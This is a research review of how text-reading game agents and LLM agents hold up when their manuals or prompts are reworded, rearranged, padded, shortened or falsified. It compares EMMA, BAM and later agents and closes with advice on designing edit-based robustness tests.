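### Training on varied wording

The most direct remedy is to vary the wording during training. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tested this with a robot policy on tasks distinguishable only by their instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered the policy's performance by 36.8 points before further training with paraphrases, and by only 4.0 points afterward. A control policy that received the same amount of further training with only the original wording still lost 43.6 points, so extra training alone does not explain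 the improvement.

A policy could also become insensitive to wording by ignoring its instructions, so the researchers gave it instructions for the wrong task. It never completed the task the scene was set up to test, which means it was still using its instructions.

EMMA's 75% on the Synonyms test is hard to interpret because either its frozen encoder or its training on varied wording could have prepared it for new synonyms. The encoder probably accounts for much of the result, since Hill and colleagues' agents learned only one name per object and still did much better with BERT. Training a copy of EMMA with a single name for each entity and repeating the test would show how much the encoder contributes.

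## Agents in which a language model chooses the moves

EMMA uses a language model only to turn descriptions into vectors, and a separate network chooses the move. In other agents, the language model chooses the move. Its input text, called the prompt, contains the rules or the goal, a description of what the agent can observe and a list of possible actions, from which the model picks one. An edit to one sentence can affect how the model processes the whole prompt, whereas EMMA encodes each description separately.

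Some researchers train the language model further in the game, while others use it unchanged. Further training can make a model depend on the exact wording of the game text it was trained on, which can make it less robust to edits.

### New names for objects and actions

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model, to play BabyAI-Text. In this grid game, the agent moves around a room of coloured keys, boxes and balls and pursues goals such as "go to the green ball". The prompt lists six possible actions, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. Observations contain phrases like "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".

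The model doesn't write a free-form answer. Instead, the agent calculates how probable each listed action is as a continuation of the prompt $p$. If action $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, its probability is

$$\pi(a\mid p)=\frac{\prod_{j}P(w_j\mid p,w_{<j})}{\sum_{a'}\prod_{j}P(w'_j\mid p,w'_{<j})}$$

where $w_{<j}$ stands for the action's earlier tokens and the sum runs over all the actions in the list. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the whole language model.

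The trained model succeeded in about 90% of episodes after 600,000 steps. A version that kept only Flan-T5's pretrained input vectors and learned everything else from scratch stayed below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Carta and colleagues then changed the words of the game and ran 1,000 test episodes without further training.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New nouns for objects, such as "tree" | No loss |
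| Invented nouns and adjectives, as in "faze dax" | 13% lower |
| Synonyms for the actions, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 0.12 (87% lower) |
| The whole game in French (navigation goals only) | 0.02 (random choice: 0.30) |

The good results with new objects are less impressive than they look, because the whole game uses the new names. An agent whose goal is the "faze dax" only has to find the same words in the observation, without knowing what a dax is. Messenger's Synonyms test is harder because the agent must match a new name to an arbitrary symbol. A closer counterpart to that test would put "couch" in the goal and "sofa" in the observation. In the 2026 experiments by Kim, Song and colleagues, language-model agents often failed to act on such matches.

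Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the reason for this robustness either. On navigation goals alone, invented words lowered the success rate of the model trained with reinforcement learning from 0.82 to 0.74. The success rate of a copy trained to imitate a perfect player fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and that of a copy trained to imitate the first model stayed at about 0.7.

Some of the training carried over to the renamed actions, since the model succeeded 1% of the time with these synonyms before training and 12% afterwards. The formula suggests why so little carried over. Rewards made the exact words "go forward" more probable in the right situations, but nothing directly did the same for "move ahead". The formula also favours short names. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a two-token action would score 0.25 and a three-token action 0.125, so renaming actions can change the agent's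 preferences just by changing their length.

Carta and colleagues also trained a copy in a game where the effects of "turn left" and "turn right" were swapped. The copy started out worse but learned about as quickly as usual. Training can evidently attach almost any effect to an action's name, and by the end the names may work more like arbitrary labels than ordinary English.

### The same facts in another layout

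Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, kept the contents of the prompt and changed how they were arranged. They trained models on BabyAI-Text and on TWC, a text game about putting household objects where they belong, and used four layouts:

- labelled lines for the actions, goal, observation and inventory
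- the same lines in a different order
- sections between opening and closing tags, as in a web page's code
- running prose.

In the household game, the prose layout also adds a few sentences about how messy the house is, so it tests added text as well as rewording.

Models that had practised on one layout did worse on the others, which Aissi and colleagues call prompt overfitting. For some of the smaller models, the success rate dropped by more than 30% when labelled lines became prose in the household game or tagged sections in BabyAI-Text. In one example with tags, the agent went back and forth between two actions four times before it found its way to the goal. Larger models had the same weakness in the household game after training on labelled lines:

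| Model | Labelled lines | Reordered | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Aissi and colleagues' conclusion that the training makes only superficial changes to the model seems too strong. In the household game, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 had an average success rate of 0.38 over the four layouts before training and 0.83 after training on one of them. Its success rate on the practised layout can't have been more than 1, so it averaged at least $(4\times0.83-1)/3\approx0.77$ on the other three, which means that most of what it learned carried over to them.

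They also compared the model's internal vectors for different prompts, using a similarity score that is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For this model in the household game, two different situations in the same layout scored 0.997 after training on one layout, while the same situation in two layouts scored 0.46. The vectors therefore reflect the layout much more than the situation.

The other results don't support treating this as the cause of the failures. The scores were almost the same before training, when the model did about equally poorly with every layout. They were also the same after training on all four layouts, when it did about equally well with every layout. Small differences between vectors can evidently carry enough information for the model to choose the right action.

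### A loss that pulls the layouts together

Aissi and colleagues' remedy is a contrastive loss, an extra training penalty that depends on which vectors are close together. Let $z_i(s)$ be the vector for situation $s$ in layout $i$, and let $s'$ be a different situation. The penalty for layouts $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\lVert z_i(s)-z_j(s)\rVert^2-\lVert z_i(s)-z_i(s')\rVert^2+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

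The penalty is the squared distance between two versions of the same situation, minus the squared distance between two different situations in the same layout, plus 1. If the squared distances are 4 and 1, the penalty is $4-1+1=4$. The penalty is zero when the first squared distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. Training minimizes the usual game loss plus half the average penalty over all pairs of layouts.

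The table gives success rates averaged over the four layouts for two sizes of Flan-T5.

| Training | Household, 78M | Household, 780M | BabyAI-Text, 78M | BabyAI-Text, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One layout | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| All four layouts | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| One layout, with the contrastive loss | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Training on all four layouts without the contrastive loss brings most of the improvement, and for the larger model in BabyAI-Text it works better than the loss. The loss helps more on a fifth layout that neither method used in training. On that layout in the household game, three models trained with the loss had success rates of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.66 for the same models trained on the four layouts without it.

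The fifth layout is only partly new, because it contains the same passage about the messy house as the prose layout. Aissi and colleagues also give no result on it for models trained on a single layout, so it is unknown how much those models struggled with it. Still, all three models improved, and training with the loss also helped a model answer questions about the household game. Its accuracy at counting objects rose to 52%, compared with 25% after training on all four layouts.

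### Why both results can hold

The two studies share several authors, a game and a model, so those can't explain why one found robustness and the other fragility. They differ in which part of the prompt they changed. During training, the agent has to read the object's name because the objects vary from episode to episode, but it can rely on the layout and the six action names, which are the same at every step.

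This also explains why, in Carta and colleagues' results, new object names did little harm but new action names did severe harm. Training seems to prepare an agent only for changes in the things that varied during training.

EMMA fits this pattern only partly. It performed well with new names, which had varied in its training, and badly when a description was missing, which had never happened in training. But an extra description was just as new to it and hurt its performance only slightly, so the agent's design matters too.

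If the explanation is right, renaming the actions between training episodes should raise success with unseen action names far above 12%, because the agent would have to read the list each time. Neither study tried this. The closest evidence is that training on four layouts made success rates much more similar across those layouts.

### Rules rewritten for another setting

Most recent tests use larger models that have not been trained on the game, so overfitting to a prompt seen in training is less of a concern. In the 474 games that Fan and colleagues built, the model reads the rules, asks questions about something hidden and then submits an answer. In a simple example, the game hides a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2.

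One of the edits changes a game's setting to education, health care, transport, manufacturing or law but keeps its structure. For example, the points of an abstract network might become patients who have been in contact with one another. The table gives success rates in percent for this edit and three others, averaged over five levels of difficulty.

| Model | Unedited | New setting | Irrelevant text | Earlier game left in prompt | One answer wrong, then corrected |
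|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 65.5 | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude-4.5 | 73.6 | 71.3 | – | – | – |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 77.5 | 57.6 |

Every model scored lower in the new setting, by at most 7 points. A high score on the original games did not guarantee a small drop. Gemini-3.1-pro and Claude-4.5 started with about the same score, but Gemini-3.1-pro lost 5.1 points and Claude-4.5 lost 2.4.

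Some of these losses may come from formatting mistakes rather than from misunderstanding the rules. Models had to write questions and answers in an exact format, and formatting mistakes ended far more episodes than running out of turns did (316 against 1 for Gemini-3.1-pro). Fan and colleagues don't break these mistakes down by edit, so it is unclear whether a new setting makes a model reason worse or just make more formatting mistakes.

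Well-known games are a poor test of rewording because a model can recognise them. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The games are equivalent because the numbers 1 to 9 can fill a three-by-three square so that every line adds up to 15. Models played about as well as they did at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and they often named it in their written reasoning. Recognising a game in this way is a form of robustness, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar game.

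Even reordering the possible actions listed in the prompt can change individual moves. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reversed that list in games with hidden cards. Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models kept the same action in 87%, 82% and 71% of matched situations, respectively. A changed move isn't necessarily worse, so these figures can't be compared directly with lost games.

### Added text

Fan and colleagues put irrelevant sentences into the rules and meaningless fragments into the game's replies. The four models they tested kept 87% to 97% of their original success rate, about the same as EMMA's 92% when it read one extra description. Leaving the full record of an earlier game in the prompt did no harm. The amount of irrelevant text seems to matter less than whether it is mixed in with the text the model is using.

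Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *AgentPerturb*, though not in games. They tested ten models on APEX-Agents, a set of office tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, and on Toolathlon, whose tasks require several software tools. Each edit changed one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. It removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of edit. They applied all twelve to 25 tasks from each set and compared the results with those of unedited runs.

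Across all the edits, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the office tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the tool tasks. Losses varied widely by model. On the office tasks, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score, GPT-5.6-Sol 5.7%, Claude Opus 5 15.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.6%. Figures for single models are rough because they come from only 25 tasks. For instance, Qwen3.8-Max's score of 12% on the unedited tool tasks is three successes.

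Irrelevant additions were the most damaging type of edit on the office tasks, judging by the five models with a full breakdown. These additions were much longer than Messenger's single sentence. Xu and colleagues instructed a language model to add at least 300 words of plausible backstory to a request or of unrelated tutorials to a procedure. Their result is therefore evidence that long distractions in real documents can do harm, but weak evidence about the effect of one irrelevant sentence in a game manual.

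A single added sentence can change a model's moves if it looks relevant. Jain and Kumar (2026) tested this in *LUDOBENCH* using Ludo, a dice game in which players race four pieces around a board and can send opponents' pieces back to the start. They showed six models 40 positions twice, once with a neutral history and once with a note that an opponent had earlier captured one of the model's pieces.

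Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of positions and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%. The other four models changed theirs in 6% or fewer. One of these, Qwen-2.5-7B, never changed its move, but it made illegal moves so often in other positions that this result is hard to interpret. With only 40 positions, Qwen-Plus's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

Resentment, or an imitation of it, explains only some of Qwen-Plus's changed moves. The model chose a retaliatory capture in 68% of positions with the neutral history and 80% with the grudge, a net increase of only 12 points, so many of the changes must have involved something else. The experiment did not include a second neutral history with different wording, which would have shown how many moves change even without a grudge.

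The note may also be somewhat relevant, since a player who has captured before might be more likely to do so again. The models are fairly old or small and agreed with a stronger search-based player only 40–46% of the time, so some of the changed moves could be improvements. Jain and Kumar's experiment is good evidence that a story can influence a model's moves, but it doesn't show that the story makes the model lose.

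### False statements and changed rules

Fan and colleagues' most damaging edit to a running game was a wrong answer to the model's second question, which the game corrected on the next turn. This lowered all four models' performance more than a new setting or irrelevant text did. Gemini-3.1-pro, the strongest model, fell the most, from 74.2% to 57.6%. The correction was explicit, so a careful reader would have lost very little. These models seem better at ignoring irrelevant text than at undoing conclusions they have already drawn.

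A false statement can also do more harm than a missing or superfluous one. Xu and colleagues looked more closely at edits to the tool descriptions for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Adding a tool that didn't exist lowered the model's success rate by 4.3 percentage points, removing a real one lowered it by 5.3, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21.1. The agent soon finds out if a tool is missing or doesn't work, but a tool with a misleading description runs without an error that would expose the problem. However, the samples are small, and these drops amount to net losses of one run in 23, one in 19 and four in 19 respectively.

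Other edits change the rules of the game itself, so the new text is true and the model has to set aside what it knows. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) fine-tuned a model that reads text and images on variations of FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, and then tested it under five new rules. The model predicted the outcomes of actions correctly 94%, 99%, 76% and 59% of the time under the first four, which ranged from reworded versions of familiar behaviour to altered effects. It did worse under the fifth, which introduced a kind of freezing not seen in training. The pattern is the same as in BabyAI-Text, although this model only predicted outcomes and didn't choose moves.

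Newer models also have trouble with unfamiliar laws, at least when they have to discover them. In *SciGame* (2026), players experiment to find out how an altered world works. The top model solved 16.7% of the tasks in one set of altered laws and 1.7% in another. Players of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) must also discover its strange rules, such as one by which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion. Neither gives the model the altered rules in writing, so a model could fail because it experiments poorly, not because it rejects the rules.

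Current models make many mistakes with written rules even when the text has not been edited. *RuleTrek* (2026) gave models long rule documents and asked which rules applied to a complicated situation. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best average score, 62.5%. It scored only 60.4% on applying the rules when it was given the correct ones, so the difficulty is not only in finding them in a long text. A fair test of a changed rule would have to separate the effect of the change from these ordinary errors. There seems to be no published test of this kind in which a current model reads the changed rule and then plays.

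### Missing text

On the tool tasks in *AgentPerturb*, removing information from the user's request harmed performance far more than any other edit. The agent could recover the missing information by asking a simulated user, or sometimes by finding it elsewhere.

In one of the office tasks, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The answer is $(X-Y)\times Z$, where $X$ is the buyer's valuation multiple (its value divided by its earnings), $Y$ is the multiple it pays and $Z$ is the earnings of the company it buys. With the task's figures, this is $(17.1-4.5)\times466=5{,}871.6$ million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted $X$ from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, did not ask for the missing multiple and submitted $4.5\times466=2{,}097$.

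They read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task but failed after an edit of any type. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. These cases come from only one model, and because they are all failures, they exclude any runs in which the agent noticed a problem and solved it.

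These results apply only partly to games. A Messenger agent has nobody to ask and no slide deck to consult, so Delete measures whether it can infer a missing fact, while *AgentPerturb* mostly measures whether an agent looks for one. The most harmful edit also differs between the two sets of tasks, so there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold in a game. The finding most likely to apply to games is that a model may continue confidently without noticing that information is missing.

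Fan and colleagues let the model choose which text to remove from actual games. They gave it every possible question with its answer, asked which answers were unnecessary, deleted those, and had it solve the game again.

| Model | Share of answers deleted | Success with all answers | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 62% | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 65% | 42.5% | 18.2% |
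| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 54.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 83% | 70.8% | 48.9% |

The large losses mainly reflect poor choices about what to delete. Unlike in Delete, the remaining text was not guaranteed to be enough to solve the game, so even a perfect reasoner might have failed.

The closest case to a missing rule arose by accident in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), which had models predict what happens next in games written in a formal language. The description of one game, about farmers, lacked two rules that common sense would suggest: a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind already held. The models assumed these rules without saying so, and the resulting predictions counted as errors because the game as written was playable without them.

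A language model may fill a gap in the text with what games of that kind usually do. EMMA has no such knowledge. Filling gaps this way could be very useful in Messenger, where a model might infer that a courier game needs exactly one message and one goal, but it would be harmful in a game with deliberately unusual rules. One accidental omission can't show whether it helps or harms more often, and those models were only predicting the next state.

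Delete is the edit with the weakest evidence for current models. There seems to be no published test that removes one statement from a game's rules, leaves enough text to infer that statement, and measures how many games the model still wins.

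## What the comparison between agents shows

Whether EMMA or BAM looks more robust depends on the measure. The table combines the results for all three edits from the June 2021 version of Hanjie and colleagues' paper. With unedited manuals, EMMA won 85% of the S2 test games and BAM won 41%.

| Edit | EMMA win rate | BAM win rate | EMMA points lost | BAM points lost | EMMA retention | BAM retention |
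|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 78% | 36% | 7 | 5 | 92% | 88% |
| Delete | 33% | 17% | 52 | 24 | 39% | 41% |
| Synonyms | 75% | 8.5% | 10 | 32.5 | 88% | 21% |

EMMA won about twice as many games as BAM under Append and Delete, and almost nine times as many under Synonyms, so it is the better choice for anyone who only needs an agent that wins. BAM lost fewer points under Append and Delete, but it had only 41 to lose, which is fewer than EMMA lost under Delete.

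Retention corrects for the agents' different starting points. By that measure, Append reduces the two agents' wins by about the same proportion, as does Delete, and the agents differ clearly only under Synonyms.

Retention, though, compares the agents on different games, because it only counts games an agent was already winning. On the S2 training games, EMMA won 96% of those with changing combinations of entities and 95% of those with fixed trios, while BAM won 85% and 22%. BAM's wins on the test games therefore probably came mostly from games in which word counts are enough to find the right links. If so, its 41% retention under Delete mostly describes those games, while EMMA's 39% describes nearly the whole test.

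Retention also treats a win rate of zero as the floor, but an agent can win a few games without using the text. If $w$ is the unedited win rate, $w'$ the win rate after the edit and $f$ the win rate without any text, a corrected version is

$$R_f=\frac{w'-f}{w-f}$$

G-ID, which reads no text, won 5.2% of the S2 test games. With that win rate as the floor, EMMA and BAM still look alike under Delete, with retention of 35% and 33%. Under Synonyms, using this floor lowers BAM's retention from 21% to 9% but leaves EMMA's at about 87%.

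The agents differ more if the floor is raised to about 17%, the share of games that a player could expect to win by moving perfectly without reading. With this floor, EMMA keeps 24% of its advantage under Delete and BAM keeps almost none. But BAM won only 8.5% of games when it couldn't read the names, so 17% is too high for an agent that plays as BAM does. The lower floor seems more realistic, and it supports the conclusion that deletion hurts both agents about equally.

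### Could the small losses be due to chance?

Hanjie and colleagues trained each agent three times, so every win rate is an average over three seeds. A standard way to check whether two such averages really differ is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its estimated uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{\bar w-\bar w'}{\sqrt{(s^2+s'^2)/3}}$$

Here $\bar w$ and $\bar w'$ are the average win rates before and after the edit, and $s$ and $s'$ are their standard deviations across seeds. In the January 2021 version of the paper, EMMA's win rate fell from 79% to 75% under Append, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 1.7. BAM's fell from 39% to 34%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 0.2. The test gives

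$$t_{\text{EMMA}}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{(1.9^2+1.7^2)/3}}\approx2.7,\qquad t_{\text{BAM}}=\frac{5}{\sqrt{(3.8^2+0.2^2)/3}}\approx2.3$$

A loss is distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level if $t$ exceeds about 2.8 for EMMA or 4.3 for BAM. BAM's threshold is higher because almost all of the uncertainty comes from its three unedited results. EMMA's $t$ is just below its threshold, and BAM's is far below. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 0 to 8 points for EMMA and −4 to 14 points for BAM.

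In the June figures, by contrast, BAM's 5-point loss is distinguishable from zero and EMMA's 7-point loss is not. A larger loss can fail the test if scores vary more between seeds. When both sets of three seeds have the same standard deviation, the loss must be about 2.3 times that deviation to pass. A 7-point loss therefore passes only if the standard deviation is below 3.1 points, and a 5-point loss only if it is below 2.2.

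The losses BAM and EMMA suffer from an extra description differ by only two points in June and one point in January, far too little to show that one agent handles the extra text better. EMMA's win rate fell in both versions, and a loss that can't be distinguished from zero isn't necessarily zero, so the results don't show that the extra description harms only BAM.

The test assumes that win rates across seeds roughly follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread, so BAM's standard deviation of 0.2 under Append may be small only by chance.

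A more serious problem is that the test treats the edited and unedited results as coming from separate agents, when the same trained copies played both. A better test would calculate the loss for each copy and then average the three losses. For EMMA in January, the standard deviation of those losses could be anything from 0.2 to 3.6 points, depending on whether the copies that did well before the edit also did well after it. $t$ could therefore be anywhere from about 35 down to 1.9. The threshold is 4.3, so the loss could be clearly significant or well within chance. For BAM, $t$ would stay below 2.5 in any case. Hanjie and colleagues give only averages and standard deviations, so we can't tell from the published figures whether EMMA's loss is significant.

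The large losses don't depend on any of this. In January, EMMA lost 43 points under Delete and BAM lost 19, which gives $t$ values of about 28 and 8.

### The January and June versions

The two versions of the paper agree on the overall pattern.

| | EMMA, January | EMMA, June | BAM, January | BAM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited win rate | 79% | 85% | 39% | 41% |
| Retention, Append | 95% | 92% | 87% | 88% |
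| Retention, Delete | 46% | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Retention, Synonyms | 91% | 88% | 28% | 21% |

In the January text, EMMA's win rate under Synonyms is almost 72%, compared with 11% for BAM. BAM's retention under Delete was about six points higher than EMMA's in January, but the uncertainty in that gap is nearly four points, so the gap isn't good evidence that BAM is more robust to deletions.

The agreement between the versions is less reassuring than agreement between two independent experiments would be, because the versions may well share some training runs. Both give EMMA the same win rates on the training games, 88% in S1 and 95% in S2.

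The test games are different, though. In January they always had two chasing entities, and there were 3,881 descriptions instead of 5,316. Because both the movements and the descriptions changed, it is unclear why EMMA's win rate on unedited text rose by six points.

The January version also includes a test with new roles but familiar movements, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from movement alone. EMMA won 90% of those games, and O-Map, which is given the correct links between sentences and objects, won 93%. Both win rates were 11 percentage points lower with a second chaser. Because O-Map had the correct links in both tests, its drop must come from how it played. EMMA's identical drop probably has the same cause.

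The win rate of G-ID, an agent without text, changed even more between versions, from 15% of test games in January to 5.2% in June. If 15% is the floor for the January results, EMMA keeps 33% of its advantage under Delete and BAM keeps 21%. The claim that deletion reduces both agents' advantages by the same proportion therefore has weaker support in the January results than in the June ones.

### Two later agents

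CRL (short for conceptual reinforcement learning) is the agent by Peng and colleagues that beat EMMA on S3. Its penalty for revealing an entity's identity is based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(c;e)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(c,e)}{p(c)\,p(e)}\right]$$

Here $e$ is the entity and $c$ is the agent's internal summary of it. The value is zero when the summary contains no information about which entity it describes. If the summary doesn't identify the dog, the agent can't rely on the roles the dog had in training.

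Nguyen and Lee call their agent LED-WM (Language-aware Encoder for Dreamer World Model). A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action, and the agent learns to play by practising in this simulator.

These are the agents' win rates on unedited test games:

| Agent | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, with curriculum | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| EMMA, trained from scratch | 85% | 45% | 10% |
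| CRL, trained from scratch | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM, trained from scratch | 100% | 52% | 35% |

On S2, the stage where Hanjie and colleagues tested the edits, neither later agent matches EMMA trained with a curriculum. LED-WM may be at a disadvantage because Nguyen and Lee list a limit of 32 steps for both S2 and S3, while the original limits are 64 and 128.

Nguyen and Lee suggest that CRL beats LED-WM on S2 because it counteracts two biases in the training games, which use only one combination of movements and link certain entities to certain roles. In their results, LED-WM won nearly all its games in the version of the test that gave entities new roles but kept the familiar mix of movements, which suggests that movement is its main problem.

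LED-WM's use of movement to match descriptions to entities might even contribute to the problem, since movement can't distinguish the entities when all three chase the agent. It is less clear why CRL does better, since its penalty on revealing the entity's identity has no obvious connection to movement. A result for CRL on the test with familiar movements would help to separate the two biases, but Peng and colleagues don't report one.

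### Which EMMA is the baseline?

Published results for EMMA on S2 range from 45% to 95%, so a new agent can look much better or much worse depending on which figure its designers compare it with.

CRL is 31 points better than EMMA trained from scratch, but 9 points worse than EMMA trained with a curriculum. The first comparison is the fairer test of the two designs, because Peng and colleagues trained both agents from scratch for 30 million steps. The curriculum, which starts with the easier stage, appears to improve EMMA by 40 points, more than replacing EMMA with CRL does. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Nguyen and Lee report results for their own agents with a curriculum, so it's unknown whether the two improvements would add up.

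Results for training EMMA from scratch differ between papers. Hanjie and colleagues reported in January 2021 that EMMA did very poorly when they trained it directly on S2, whereas Peng and colleagues' copy won 96% of the training games. Longer training may explain the difference.

The 95% comes from Nguyen and Lee's comparison, which lists EMMA's training win rates as test results and so makes their own agent, LED-WM, look worse against EMMA. With the correct figures, LED-WM's lead over EMMA on S3 grows from 13 points to 25, and its deficit on S2 shrinks from 43 points to 33.

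They also credit the results for EMMA without a curriculum to Zhang and colleagues, whose paper contains no such win rates. The figures match those of Peng and colleagues. The S3 figure that Peng and colleagues give for EMMA also calls for some caution, because it is the same 10% that Hanjie and colleagues reported for EMMA with a curriculum. Peng and colleagues may have copied it from there instead of measuring it again, in which case the comparison on S3 mixes two training schedules.

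### Results that use other measures

Two more agents are hard to place because their designers didn't report win rates on the standard test games. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, Dynalang, which also learns a world model. It reads one token of text at each time step and learns to predict what it will see and read next and what reward it will receive. Dynalang learned the S3 training games better than EMMA did, but Lin and colleagues used only two seeds and reported results only for Messenger's training games.

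Nguyen and Lee later trained Dynalang with the published code and tried it on the test games. They report win rates of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 on the three stages. The other agents' results in the same table are percentages, so it is unclear whether these figures mean 3–4% or 0.03–0.04%, but Dynalang failed on new games either way. An agent can evidently fit the hardest training games without learning to use a new manual, so its training results are very weak evidence of how it would handle an edited one.

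Zhang and colleagues combined EMMA's attention with a world model to make EMMA-LWM. They tested agents trained with it on Messenger-WM, their own version of S2, and reported average rewards. A win is worth 1.5 points, a loss after picking up the message −0.5 and any other loss −1. An average reward of $R$ therefore only narrows the win rate $w$ to a range:

$$\frac{R+0.5}{2}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{R+1}{2.5}$$

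On the hardest Messenger-WM games, the best agent trained with EMMA-LWM averaged 0.62, which means it won between 56% and 65% of games. Nguyen and Lee's LED-WM averaged 1.16, a win rate between 83% and 86%, without the expert guidance that Zhang and colleagues used. The gap is large, although the two papers used different samples of games.

LED-WM also scores far higher on Messenger-WM than the 52% it achieved on the S2 test, although both tests include new roles and new combinations of movement. The main difference is that the Messenger-WM training games contain several combinations, such as two chasers and one stationary entity. This is further evidence that LED-WM does poorly on S2 because the way entities moved varied too little during training.

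None of this shows how the later agents would handle edited manuals. Neither Nguyen and Lee nor Zhang and colleagues repeated the Append, Delete or Synonyms tests, and the main results of Peng and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues do not include them. EMMA and BAM therefore seem to be the only agents with published results for all three edits.

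## How to design a test of edited text

Anyone comparing a newer agent with EMMA and BAM will have to run the edits again, and the original versions have some weaknesses. The Delete test averages results over three very different deletions, the Synonyms test changes the sentences as well as the names, and none of the edits changes what the agent should do. Deciding first what a perfect reader would do with the edited manual makes it easier to design a good edit.

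### Four effects on the correct behaviour

An edit can leave the correct behaviour unchanged, leave it inferable, make it unknowable or change it. The table gives examples for the manual in which the ship is the enemy, the thief has the message and the queen is the goal.

| Correct behaviour | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Add a line about an absent orb, or call the thief a pickpocket | About as many wins as before |
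| Inferable | Delete the thief's line | About as many wins as before, by elimination |
| Unknowable | Delete the thief's line and the queen's line | As many wins as the best guess allows |
| Changed | Give the queen the message and make the thief the goal | Going to the queen first |

In the unknowable example, either the thief or the queen could have the message. The player has to guess which to touch first, so even a perfect reader wins only half the time. The limit is also 50% if the one remaining line is about the message or the goal, because the player then has to guess which of the other two is the enemy. An agent that wins far more than 50% must be getting information from a source other than the text, such as a bias in which entities get which roles.

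When an edit changes the correct behaviour, stability is a failure, because an agent that keeps to its old route loses.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction in CheckList, a method for testing language models with many small, targeted examples. Invariance tests use edits that shouldn't affect the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change whether a model rates the tweet as positive or negative, but Google's rating service failed this test 20.8% of the time. Directional expectation tests use edits with a predictable effect. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, but Google's service failed 34.6% of these tests. *Beyond Value* (2022) adapts CheckList to reinforcement-learning agents that plan ahead.

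An invariance test for a game should compare wins, and perhaps the order in which the agent touches the entities, but not individual moves. A rating service gives one answer, whereas many different routes can win a game. If an added sentence makes the agent step left and then up instead of up and then left, that change is not an error.

Contrast sets are the closest precedent for testing edits that change the correct behaviour. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test questions, usually so that the right answer changed. They then measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every version correctly. In a task that involved judging whether a sentence was true of two photographs, a model answered 76.4% of the original questions and 61.1% of the edited ones correctly,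 but it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets.

Messenger is well suited to this measure. A researcher can have the agent play pairs of games with the same three entities and starting positions but different role assignments, then count the pairs in which it wins both. A fixed plan can win only one game in each pair, so an agent that doesn't read would score about zero, however well it moves. If results were independent, an agent that won 85% of games would win both in 72% of pairs.

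### Passing without reading

An agent that ignores its text passes every invariance test, because the edits can't affect it. Its retention would be 100% under Append, Delete and Synonyms, higher than EMMA's. In Messenger, its low win rate on unedited text would reveal that it ignores the text, but in many other tasks an agent can do well without the text.

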